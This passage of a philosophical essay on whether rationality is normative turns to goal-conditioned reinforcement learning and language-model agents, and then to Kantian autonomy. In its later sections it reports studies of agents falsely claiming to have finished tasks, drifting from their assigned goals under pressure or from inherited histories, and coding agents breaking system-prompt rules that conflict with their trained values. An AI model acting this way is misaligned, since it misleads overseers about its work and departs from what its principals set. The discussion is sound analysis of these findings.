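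Kolodny also argues from the way people deliberate. When the man on the sofa considers whether to go for a run, he thinks about his heart, the rain and how much he hates running. He doesn't consider whether a run would make his intentions fit together, and we would find him a little odd if he went for that reason. People typically don't treat requirements of rationality as reasons, and Kolodny thinks that in many cases they couldn't. Anyone who believes such reasons exist therefore has to explain why people rarely consider them. The argument doesn't prove that there are no such reasons, since a generous man seldom thinks about generosity either.

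### Looking through to the person's own beliefs

If there is no reason to be rational, it is puzzling that calling people irrational has any effect on them. Kolodny explains this with his transparency account. When we tell someone that rationality requires something of him, we are pointing to what he already believes he has reason to do, not giving him a new reason. If Howard thinks that the injections are well worth the pain, calling him irrational reminds him of this judgment, and he feels its force because it is his own. The judgment may still be wrong. The man who trusts the astrologer also feels that he ought to sell his house, though he has no reason to. So on Kolodny's account rationality only appears normative, and the appearance comes from the person's own view of his reasons.

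Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, identifies a sense in which morality and prudence are normative but etiquette and freemasonry are not. On the transparency account, which he traces to T. M. Scanlon as well as Kolodny, rationality seems not to be normative in this sense either. But unlike the rules of a lodge, which mean nothing to an outsider, rationality will have a pull on everyone, because everyone has beliefs about what he has reason to do. Still, *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the account fails to explain why rationality seems normative if it isn't, and proposes a genuinely normative role for it.

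The account works best for people who act against their own judgment. It needs an extra step to cover means-end incoherence, because the man on the sofa may have no view about whether to get up or give up on health. Suppose that whenever someone is incoherent in this way, there is some particular change he ought to make. If he knows this and can see that he is incoherent, he can work out that he ought to change something, and so he ought to think about what. Once he reaches a view and acts on it, he has done what his own judgment requires, even if he has made the wrong change. That would explain why becoming coherent seems to put something right.

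But in some cases people become coherent against their own judgment. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to give up this intention, and has not yet intended any means. She then decides to poison the office coffee. Her decision is terrible, even by her own judgment, but her attitudes now fit together in one respect in which they previously did not. Her judgment about her reasons can't explain this, because it was against the poison. The woman who wants rum but can't be bothered to find her car keys presents the same difficulty.

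### The claim that something else is always wrong

In papers from 2007 and 2008, Kolodny developed another explanation. Perhaps anyone who is incoherent has some attitude that he has independent reason to change, or lacks one that he has independent reason to have, and this is always what is wrong with him, rather than the incoherence itself. The madman who won't press the button is an easy case, because his fault is his intention to start the war. His incoherence is a sign of that fault, which would be just as bad without it.

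To show that incoherence always involves a mistake of this kind, one would have to find a pattern in what people ought to believe and intend. In the simpler of the encyclopedia entry's two patterns, at least one of three things is true in any situation. In the case of the man on the sofa, he ought not to believe that he will be healthy only if he intends to exercise, he ought not to intend to be healthy, or he ought to intend to exercise. If he is incoherent, he has that belief and intends to be healthy but doesn't intend to exercise, so he has gone wrong whichever of the three is true.

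1. Suppose it is false that he ought not to have the belief. Then he ought to have it, on the assumption that the evidence never leaves a belief merely optional for someone who is considering the matter.
2. Suppose it is also false that he ought not to intend to be healthy. Then he ought to intend it, on the assumption that no end is merely optional either.
3. A person ought to intend something only if he ought to do it, so the man ought to make himself healthy.
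4. If he ought to make himself healthy, and ought to believe that he will do so only if he intends to exercise, then he ought to intend to exercise.

So if the first two things are false, the third is true. The argument never mentions a requirement to be coherent.

Its last step relies on the idea that if someone ought to achieve an end, he ought to take the necessary means. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate case casts doubt on this. Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and to do so he must first accept the commission. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review, and the book will go unreviewed, so it seems that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter prefers to say that Procrastinate ought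 to accept. This is plausible, since his laziness looks like a poor excuse for declining.

The assumption that no end is merely optional is a more serious problem. Suppose a shopper ought to buy a can of beans, and the shelf holds two equally good cans, one on the left and one on the right. He may intend to take the left one, but it is not true that he ought to, because the right one would do just as well. Taking the left can is merely optional, as are most of the things people do.

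He is incoherent if he intends to take the left can and believes, correctly, that he will take it only if he intends to reach past a display of soup, but doesn't intend to reach past it. Yet his belief is well supported, so he ought to have it. His end is permitted. And it is false that he ought to intend to reach past the soup, because he could take the can on the right. All three parts of the pattern are therefore false of him, so he has every attitude he ought to have and none he ought to lack.

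One reply is that once the shopper has picked the left can, his intention may give him slightly more reason to take it, so he ought to intend to reach for it. Schroeder has explored a reply of this kind, and Broome and John Brunero have criticised the view that intentions provide reasons in this way. The reply is hard to believe, because if the shopper changed his mind halfway and took the right can, he would not have done anything he ought not to do. And if intending to take a can of beans can create a reason to take it, intending to murder someone can presumably create a reason to do that, which is the conclusion everyone in the debate wanted to avoid.

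### Whole combinations of intentions

A more complicated pattern avoids the difficulty by considering the shopper's intentions together. Since he doesn't intend to reach past the soup, he ought to believe that he doesn't. He also ought to believe that he will take the left can only if he intends to reach past the soup, so he ought to believe that he won't take it. Intending to take it is then pointless. If there is always some reason against having an intention, perhaps because intentions use up attention, he would do better without this one. So intending the end without the means is never his best option, though the best might be to intend both or to intend neither.

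This explains what is wrong with the shopper without appealing to a requirement to be coherent. It uses much the same ideas as Way's argument about wasted effort, though Way uses them to support a reason to be coherent as such. Its weak point is the demanding assumption that someone who lacks an intention ought to know that he lacks it. People can fail to notice an intention they have, as the woman with the shopping trip did, and it must be easier still to fail to notice that they lack one.

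People can also become coherent in the wrong way. Suppose the man on the sofa ought to intend both to be healthy and to exercise. He persuades himself that exercise does nothing for health, and then gives up on health as well. He now has none of the attitudes he ought to have, yet many philosophers think he has met some requirement, because his attitudes no longer clash.

One reply is that the man must be coherent to have the attitudes he ought to have, and that we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought. So by becoming coherent he has done one thing he ought. But this reasoning has implausible results. If you ought to post a letter, it would follow that you ought to either post it or burn it, since you can't post it without doing one or the other. You could then meet a requirement by burning the letter. Worse, the man can't intend to exercise without either intending to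 exercise or being incoherent, so he would also have met a requirement by staying on the sofa, still incoherent.

Kolodny would do better to deny that the man has put anything right. The man has replaced an open conflict with a false belief and a neglected heart, and a doctor who saw him before and after would not think he had improved. This seems correct about him, but it is harder to accept about the woman with the poisoned coffee. We are just as inclined to say that something now fits together in her case, and that inclination has nothing to do with improvement.

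### Kiesewetter and Lord

Kiesewetter, in 2017, and Errol Lord, in 2018, took this line further. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe the view as reducing structural rationality to substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, which someone fails to do when she gambles her savings on a horse. On one version of the reduction, a person is structurally irrational if she has a combination of attitudes that guarantees, whatever her situation, that at least one of them is substantively irrational. For example, no evidence could adequately support both believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't, so whoever believes both has at least one belief that she shouldn't have.

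Broome objects to treating a failure to respond to reasons as irrational. In his example, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella, which is a decisive reason not to eat it. But she doesn't know this, so she isn't irrational if she eats it. Kiesewetter and Lord reply that rationality concerns only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available to her, and Lois's evidence gives her no reason to leave the fish.

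The reduction is attractive partly because it explains why we can spot incoherence without knowing which attitude is at fault. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is mistaken and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but both can see that he is irrational. If holding both beliefs guarantees that one of them is unsupported, both observers can know this while disagreeing about which one.

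But the shopper case is still a problem. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe someone whose reasons permit her to cycle to the supermarket but don't require it, and whose evidence shows that she can get there only if she gets on her bike. If she intends to go but doesn't intend to get on her bike, her reasons need not forbid any one of her attitudes. So the guarantee can hold for contradictory beliefs and still fail for means and ends, the case that matters for the instrumental principle.

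Epistemologists will understandably be less worried by the reduction for belief than practical philosophers are by the reduction for intention. Evidence that leaves it entirely open what to believe usually supports suspending judgment, but reasons that leave it entirely open which can of beans to buy don't support leaving the shop without one.

### Raz on functioning well

Joseph Raz, who called instrumental rationality a myth in 2005, holds that someone who is means-end incoherent is not exercising his rational capacities well. This explanation does not rely on any pattern of reasons. It is an evaluation, like saying that someone's eyesight is poor. Properly working capacities are valuable in general, but, as Broome agreed, that gives nobody a reason to be coherent on a particular occasion. If a man can't shake off an intention to kill his boss, nothing is gained by his pursuing it efficiently.

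Raz takes a similar view of contradictory beliefs. If someone's beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but he doubts it follows that there is any belief the person ought to give up. In the paradox of the heap, for example, it seems that one grain of sand is not a heap, that adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, and that a million grains are a heap. These claims can't all be true, but someone who knows this may reasonably go on believing each of them until a better solution is found.

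This view fits the shopper, who seems to have had a small mental lapse rather than flouted a reason. The usual objection is that it makes irrationality too much like short-sightedness. When we tell the man on the sofa he is being irrational, we expect him to do something about it, and when he notices his incoherence, he feels some pressure to change. Nobody feels pressure to see better because an optician has told him his eyes are weak. Raz can answer that the comparison is limited, because a person can adjust his intentions by thinking but can't adjust his eyes that way. So the pressure may just be what it feels like when a capacity for thought starts to correct itself.

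### Brunero and Worsnip in defence of coherence

John Brunero's 2020 book on instrumental rationality and Alex Worsnip's 2021 book on coherence both reject the idea that something other than the incoherence itself is always at fault. Brunero explains incoherence by what it takes for each attitude to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. If the shopper is right that he will take the left can only if he intends to reach past the soup, then he won't take it, because he doesn't intend to reach, and his intention will fail. If he does take the can, his belief was false. His attitudes therefore ensure that one of them will fail. Other philosophers, including Fink, have since tried to explain coherence in general along these lines.

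Brunero's simple explanation covers the shopper without assuming that he knows what he intends. It also covers the woman with the poison, because her plan is certain to fail until she decides on the means. But it does not answer Kolodny's challenge. If the ruler's intention to stay in power is bound to fail because he won't intend the murder, that is good, and it is not clear why he should mind, except that he wants to stay in power.

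Worsnip does name a reason, but it is a reason to deliberate in a certain way, treating incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. It is not a reason to have any particular attitude or even to avoid a combination of them. The ruler should not include among his options keeping his end and his belief while leaving out the murder. He can resign, commit the murder or find out that he was wrong about his rival, and he should choose among these for ordinary reasons, which favour resigning. The reason to be coherent thus never counts in favour of the killing. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate like this. Kolodny could ask what makes it fitting, but that question is less damaging here than it was for reasons to be coherent, because it is hard to imagine someone seriously weighing a plan that he can see would defeat itself.

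Worsnip also distinguishes coherence from responsiveness to reasons, which some philosophers think are ultimately the same. Suppose a fan believes that the Orioles will win today because she honestly overestimates the strength of her evidence. She has failed to respond to her reasons, but her belief doesn't clash with anything else she thinks. Worsnip and Fogal conclude that incoherence is a conflict between attitudes. In 2024, Fogal disputed the common assumption that attitudes are coherent as long as they don't conflict.

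One can believe in coherence and still reject the instrumental principle. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan holds that practical rationality has a structure of its own that does not reduce to responding to apparent reasons, but denies that this structure is one of means and ends. He notes that this view is unusual, because most philosophers agree that if there are any basic requirements of coherence, an instrumental one is among them. His example is someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy and so intends to knock before coming into her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in at that moment, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which he has respected it. Sylvan thinks that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is like this, and concerns what to do for the sake of something one values. The example is good, but the man on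 the sofa doesn't fit it so easily, since exercise is not what being healthy consists in.

### If there is nothing to ground

Korsgaard's argument starts from the premise that people ought to take the means to their ends. If Kolodny is right, there is no such fact about coherence for her to explain. Finlay also rejects her premise, but unlike Finlay, Kolodny can accept that Howard wills a long life while refusing the injections, and that he is making a serious mistake. Howard's mistake is failing to act on his excellent reasons to go on living.

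This partly supports Korsgaard. She thought that an "ought" about means gets its authority from reasons for ends, and Kolodny's account of Howard relies on such reasons. But Kolodny takes these reasons as given instead of deriving them from what it is to will something, and they don't have to make any end compulsory.

Korsgaard could reply that asking for a reason to be coherent repeats the rationalist's error, since Howard committed himself to the means when he willed the end. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a reason would get Howard into the clinic. But Kolodny asked what Howard ought to do, and the reply explains how a commitment can move him without showing that he ought to honour it. Unless Korsgaard can answer Kolodny, her standard of willing comes close to Raz's standard of functioning well, by which the madman can will badly and still have no reason to press the button.

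## What a goal-conditioned agent does when it pursues a goal

Korsgaard, Broome and Kolodny disagree about what reason requires of people who intend ends, but all three start with someone who already intends one. It is less clear whether a computer program ever intends an end. Engineers build programs that pursue whatever goal someone supplies, and some of these programs generate goals themselves. How such a program works determines whether it could be incoherent in the way the man on the sofa is.

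Many goal-conditioned agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, a number that its designers' formula assigns to each outcome. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. At each step the program takes an action a in its current state s and reaches a new state s′. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards count for less because the designers multiply them by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for each step of delay.

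Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function and so one task. In the goal-conditioned version, the goal g is a further input, and the reward depends on it. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = average over g of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the reward R(s, a, s′ | g) for one step, and E is the expected total reward when the program follows π, averaged over all the goals that come up in training.

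Suppose a program starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and can move one cell left or right at a time. The goal is cell 1 or cell 5, with equal probability. The program gets a reward of 1 when it enters the goal cell, which ends the run, and nothing before that. With a discount of 0.9, arriving on the second move is worth 0.9, on the third 0.81, and so on. A policy that always goes right regardless of the goal scores 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.45, while a policy that heads straight for the goal scores 0.9 every time.

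Colas and colleagues trace the idea of a program with many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Early systems trained a separate policy for each goal. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value functions, which use a single network to estimate how much reward to expect from any state given any goal. These also worked for goals that had not come up in training. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues developed hindsight relabelling, which lets a program learn from its failures. If the program is supposed to reach cell 5 but ends up in cell 1, the training procedure relabels the record as a successful attempt to reach cell 1. A person who did this would be like Korsgaard's empiricist, for whom whatever someone pursues turns out to have been his end. The relabelling is harmless in training because it changes only the stored record, not the fact that the program's goal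 on that run was cell 5 and it missed.

### Programs that generate their goals

Colas and colleagues call a program autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it selects its own goals. Before each run, its goal-sampling policy draws a goal. The program acts on that goal for the whole run, scores itself, and then updates its policy for acting and perhaps how it draws goals. In the simplest systems, the designers decide which goals are possible and what counts as reaching them, while more advanced systems learn both. Goals can be positions, images or sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes how such a program can form its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every achievable goal.

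The program needs a way to rank its goals, and one common measure is learning progress, the rate at which it is getting better at each one. Suppose its success rate has risen from 95% to 96% at opening a door and from 20% to 45% at stacking two blocks, but has stayed at 0% at lifting a block that is glued to the floor. A sampling rule that favours learning progress will mostly pick stacking. Once the program stacks reliably, its progress slows and the rule picks other goals more often. Its goals therefore keep changing, but always for the same purpose, which the designers chose.

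Whether a program counts as autotelic also depends on where we draw its boundary. In Agent57, which plays Atari games, a mechanism selects a number at the start of each training run that sets the balance between two kinds of reward. Its designers presented this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we treat the number as a goal and the mechanism as part of the agent, the same program counts as autotelic.

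Their definition of a goal comes from psychology, where a goal is a representation of a future object that the organism "is committed to approach or avoid". Their formal definition has two parts, a code for the goal and a function that measures progress towards it, and leaves out commitment. Instead, the training loop draws a goal once and keeps it until the run is over.

### Changing goals at every step

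The corridor example shows what happens without that loop. Suppose the goal alternates between cell 5 and cell 1 on each move, starting with cell 5. The program follows the policy that training produced, which is the best one for each goal. The table gives the value of each move, assuming that the current goal stays the same until the program reaches it and that the program moves as well as possible after that move.

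| Program is in | Current goal | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | Cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Cell 3 | Cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Cell 4 | Cell 5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 4 | Cell 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

In cell 3 with cell 5 as the goal, the program would arrive on the second move if it went right, which is worth 0.9, and on the fourth if it went left, which is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. So it moves right, into cell 4. The goal is now cell 1, so it moves left, back to cell 3. It goes back and forth between these two cells forever and never collects any reward, even though every move is the best one for its current goal. If it had kept each goal until it arrived, it would have reached cell 5 on the second move, cell 1 on the sixth and cell 5 again on the tenth.

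The program does not seem to have violated any requirement. The instrumental principle applies at each moment to the ends an agent has then, and the program always takes the means to its current goal. It is never in the state that Broome's requirement forbids. The policy is also faultless by the standard of its training, which was based on the assumption that goals last for a whole run. The 0.9 in the table depends on that assumption, which is false here. But the program need not contain any false prediction, since its policy may be just a list of which way to move for each cell and goal.

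The program's first move to the right is a mistake if we give it a larger objective. Suppose it scores whenever it reaches whatever goal is current, and can foresee the changes. Then its best first move is left, even though that is the worse move for its current goal. On the second move the goal is cell 1, which is now one step away, and the program gets a reward of 0.9 instead of nothing. If the program's end is to collect reward over time, the instrumental principle explains why moving right was a mistake. But if its only goals are the two cells, the pacing is a failure only to someone who wanted it to get somewhere.

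The program could change goals often and still arrive. If a coin toss picked the goal before each move, the program would wander at random and reach an end after four moves on average. So a rule against changing goals often would address the wrong problem, both for the program and for the man who enjoys starting new hobbies. The man can regret that he never learned Spanish, but the program keeps no record of its past goals.

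### Whose mistake it is

A badly trained policy is easier to fault. Suppose that in cell 4, with cell 5 as the goal, the program moves left. If that combination rarely came up in training, the program might estimate the value of moving left at 0.95 and of moving right at 0.6. It would then choose the move it rates higher, and its error would be like that of someone who takes a useless pill believing it will help his heart. The program might also move left even though its estimates are correct, because many training methods make a program act at random now and then so that it tries new things. This looks a little like Howard leaving the clinic, but the move isn't a refusal, because it comes from randomness the designers built in.

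The fault may also lie in the reward. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) discusses what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem, the difficulty of specifying our objectives precisely enough for a machine to pursue them safely. Suppose the designers want the program to go to cell 5 and stay there, but they reward it for each entry and forget to end the run. It will step in and out of cell 5 until they stop it. The mistake is the designers', because this is the best policy for the reward they wrote.

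Korsgaard might say that a goal-conditioned policy is for reaching goals, so one that moves left from cell 4 is defective by its own constitutive standard. But having such a standard doesn't make the policy an agent that ought to do better, since a house has one too, and when it leaks we blame the builder.

Engineers can also add a controller, a separate program that keeps an agent working on a goal until a stopping condition is met. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on language models, which generate text and can be set up to use tools such as search. When asked to collect a certain number of items, these agents often submitted duplicates or claimed to have finished when they had not. A controller that tracked progress and relied on an outside check of the count eliminated duplicates and reached 69–78% success. In another kind of task, a controller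 that tracked the remaining work succeeded in 25–50% of cases in settings where the standard controllers completed none.

A controller like this would get the corridor program to its goal. It would also give the goal a standing that later inputs can't dislodge, as Korsgaard thinks willing does for an end. But a controller with no other stopping condition would keep pursuing the goal just as persistently if it were pointless or impossible. The husband who gives up on getting the sapphire ring because he would have to steal it has a reason to stop, and such a controller can't take that reason into account.

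### Plans that agents state and don't follow

Language-model agents often write out a plan before they act. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether they follow it. Three models each chose a type of plan, wrote one, and worked through the task step by step with the plan in view. A set of rules then checked whether all the declared steps had occurred in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks in a simulated home, the agents kept to the plan in 22–27% of runs, depending on the model. The figure was 12–25% on software repairs, and 28–45% and 42–68% on two sets of web tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps, but under 10% of plans with six or seven.

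Departing from a plan isn't in itself means-end incoherence, because most steps in a plan are one way of doing something among several. An agent that plans to look in the drawer and then on the shelf, but tries the shelf first, has neglected no necessary means. Still, Oota and colleagues found that success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when separate programs enforced each type of plan. Some of that gain may not come from enforcement, since the program for one type tries several plans and keeps the most promising result. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations and improve success. They also found that a poor plan was worse than none, so an agent with a poor plan may do well to abandon it.

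*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes keeping to a plan from keeping to a goal. Its agents built three-dimensional browser games from scratch, typically over several hours and about a thousand calls to the model. For three of the agents, another language model reviewed a sample of actions from each run and judged that 96–100% of them still served the task. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in every sampled action at first but in only 91% during the last quarter, while all its actions still served the goal. Nearly all the unplanned work was adaptation, typically to additions approved after the agent had written the plan. A sensible person also revises means in this way without giving up the end. The reviewer judged only whether each action was aimed at the task, not whether it worked.

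### Experiments on goal drift

Unlike those agents, the ones in Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) always faced something that could draw them away from their goals, or had faced it earlier. Each of four language models played a portfolio manager at a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else, gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one setting, emails and news articles put pressure on the model to pursue profit instead, but never told it to change its goal. In another, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its main goal, notice when it had made enough, and switch back.

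The researchers measured goal drift as the drop in the share of available money invested in suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random variations. With a plain statement of the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" cut drift significantly in every case. Returning to the original goal after pursuing a temporary one was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The models drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the wrong stocks.

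To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of a single repeated token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They concluded that the models tend to continue patterns in their own record, though they call this evidence only suggestive. On this explanation, a drifting agent resembles Bratman's cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookshop but rides past out of habit.

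At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the model what its goal was. The models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. An agent that says its goal is profit and buys profitable stocks is coherent, even though it isn't following its instructions. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both still in the text, but the model fails to connect them. An agent whose goal is missing is like a woman who has forgotten her shopping trip entirely. She can't be incoherent about that end because she no longer has it.

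Howard's case requires an agent that keeps its end and still doesn't take the means. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding one. It puts newer models in the same simulation, and under 30 steps of pressure only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. But when the newer models took over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned reliably to the original goal. In another test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps reducing emissions as a temporary goal and then 10 more in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Most recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, though their instructions required them to use the entire budget, including money already invested.

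If these models intended to maximise profit and believed that this required selling, they were means-end incoherent. The second condition is doubtful because the scores don't show whether the models thought selling was necessary. GPT-5-mini drifted when Menon and colleagues left the explicit requirement about existing holdings out of the prompt, but consistently did not drift when they included it. So at least some apparent refusals are misunderstandings. The clearer prompt made little difference for most of the other models, though. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from inherited drift.

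Values instilled in training may also compete with the goal in the prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three coding agents broke a rule in their system prompt more often when it opposed values they strongly favoured, such as security and privacy. A human programmer who refused to leave out a security check would have a conflict of ends, and we might think better of him for refusing.

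### Whether such programs intend anything

Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs, are not. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, meaning its effect on what the program encounters next. In the corridor, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 brings no reward, but the trained program makes it because moves like it led to reward in training. The program therefore selects means for what they lead to. A program that compared routes on a map of the corridor before moving would come closer to acting for a reason, since it would represent both the goal and the way there.

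This gives programs something like means and ends, but it doesn't yet make them subject to rational requirements. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. If those norms don't apply to the corridor program either, it could pace forever without being irrational.

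Hofweber and colleagues ask which language models could have beliefs. They hold that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to match the training data, so they can be false without being defective. But developers usually train a model further on human ratings of its answers. If the raters favor truthful answers, truth can become a standard for the model's states, and some of them can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions for later work.

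One could extend their argument to intentions, but it would then also cover things that don't seem to have any. An intention succeeds when the agent carries it out, as Brunero says. Goal-conditioned training favours internal states that help the program reach g, so the state that encodes g might acquire reaching g as its standard of success, and would then look like an intention. However, the best policy for the corridor fits in a table with ten entries, one for each combination of cell and goal. Training could produce such a table, and each entry would be right or wrong depending on whether it led to the goal, but hardly anyone would say that the table intends to reach cell 5.

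The table does little of what intentions do for people. On Bratman's view, an intention settles what to do, prompts a search for means, and rules out incompatible options. Language-model agents do more of this. They write plans, work out how to carry them out, revise them, and can stay on a task for hours. Often a controller or a stored record outside the model helps keep them on course. This need not count against their having intentions, because a woman who relies on her diary to remember the dentist still intends to go. It may mean that the agent is the whole system rather than the language model alone.

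Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems operate "within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But where a goal came from seems a poor test of whether an agent intends it. A courier whose employer chooses every address still intends to deliver the parcels, and he is incoherent if he knows he needs the van to deliver them but won't get into it. Where his goals came from matters more to whether he is autonomous.

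A stronger reason for doubt is that a goal seems to affect these programs only while it is in the input. If cell 1 replaces cell 5 as the goal, the corridor program turns round at once, without having to overcome or give up anything. This is closer to having a strongest desire than to willing an end in Korsgaard's sense. Language-model agents are harder to classify because an earlier goal can still affect what they do after their instructions change, though this may be only a tendency to continue the record.

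Arike and colleagues avoid the question by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treating a system as a rational agent with goals because doing so yields useful predictions. They make no claims about what goes on inside it. Someone who wanted to go further could start with the models that kept the environmental stocks. Their stated goal wasn't empty, because their new investments matched it. If one of these models also stated that it had to sell the old stocks to reach that goal, and then kept them, it would be natural to call the model incoherent, and anyone who thought that only a person could be incoherent would have to argue for that view.

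## Whether choosing its own goals can make an agent self-legislating

A program that chooses its own goals is autonomous in the everyday sense, but Kant's sense is narrower. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* quotes his definition of autonomy as the will's being a law to itself "independently of any property of the objects of volition", which means regardless of what the will aims at. On this definition, a short argument seems to show that no choice of goals could make a program autonomous.

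1. Every instruction that a goal-conditioned agent follows has the form "given goal g, do this".
2. If someone changes g, or the agent picks g for itself, the condition changes but the form does not.
3. An agent is self-legislating only if it has a law that doesn't depend on its ends.
4. So no choice of goals can make a goal-conditioned agent self-legislating.

The corridor program moves right whether a person or a sampling rule inside the program sets cell 5 as its goal. In *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, Franz argues that AI systems operate only by hypothetical imperatives and are therefore heteronomous, Kant's word for a will that takes its law from something outside itself. The conclusion that goal-conditioned programs like this one are also heteronomous is an inference from Kant's definition and from how engineers train such programs.

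### Rules that hold whatever the goal

The claim about form has exceptions. Suppose the designers subtract 10 from the reward whenever the corridor program enters cell 2. After training, the program will avoid cell 2 whatever its goal g is, even if the goal is cell 1 and the only way there is through cell 2. But nobody would call the program self-legislating because of this rule, since it came from the designers. Kant requires the law to come from the agent's own reason and to hold whatever the agent's ends are. The exception therefore doesn't defeat the argument, because a built-in rule isn't a choice of goals.

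The sampling rule is another exception. "Practise whatever you are improving at fastest" doesn't take any goal as given. If the program has getting better as an end, the rule is an ordinary hypothetical imperative. If it has no such end, the rule is like the one about cell 2. Either way, drawing goals adds nothing of the kind Kant had in mind. But the example suggests that if an agent could legislate for itself, we should look for the law in the principle by which it chooses goals.

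One can also reject the third premise by using "autonomy" differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines it as the ability to decide one's goal of action, a definition taken from Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. A self-driving car that its owner can override is not autonomous in this sense. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy that matters for a system's capabilities from Kantian autonomy, which also involves the ability to act in accordance with the moral law. These definitions are useful, but they change the question rather than answer it differently.

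Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, raise a more serious difficulty. Most readers take Kant to hold that we give ourselves the moral law. If we do so for a reason, we are already bound by a reason we didn't give ourselves. If we do so for no reason, the law is arbitrary and we could repeal it. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that Kant never clearly claims that we give ourselves the moral law. On their reading, he asks us to act as if we were making particular laws, such as the law against lying, through our maxims. The supreme principle behind these laws is a basic principle of practical reason that nobody gives.

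If they are right, an agent can be autonomous without having made its most basic principle. This weakens the complaint that a machine's principles come from someone else, because no human being made the moral law either. But it doesn't show that a program becomes autonomous by choosing its own goals, since autonomy still requires a principle that doesn't depend on one's ends. Choosing goals also leads to a version of the paradox, because the program must either choose by a standard it already has or choose at random.

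### Whether a program follows hypothetical imperatives at all

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also hold that current AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives. In their view, programmers choose rules that will please users, so users' happiness determines a machine's conduct.

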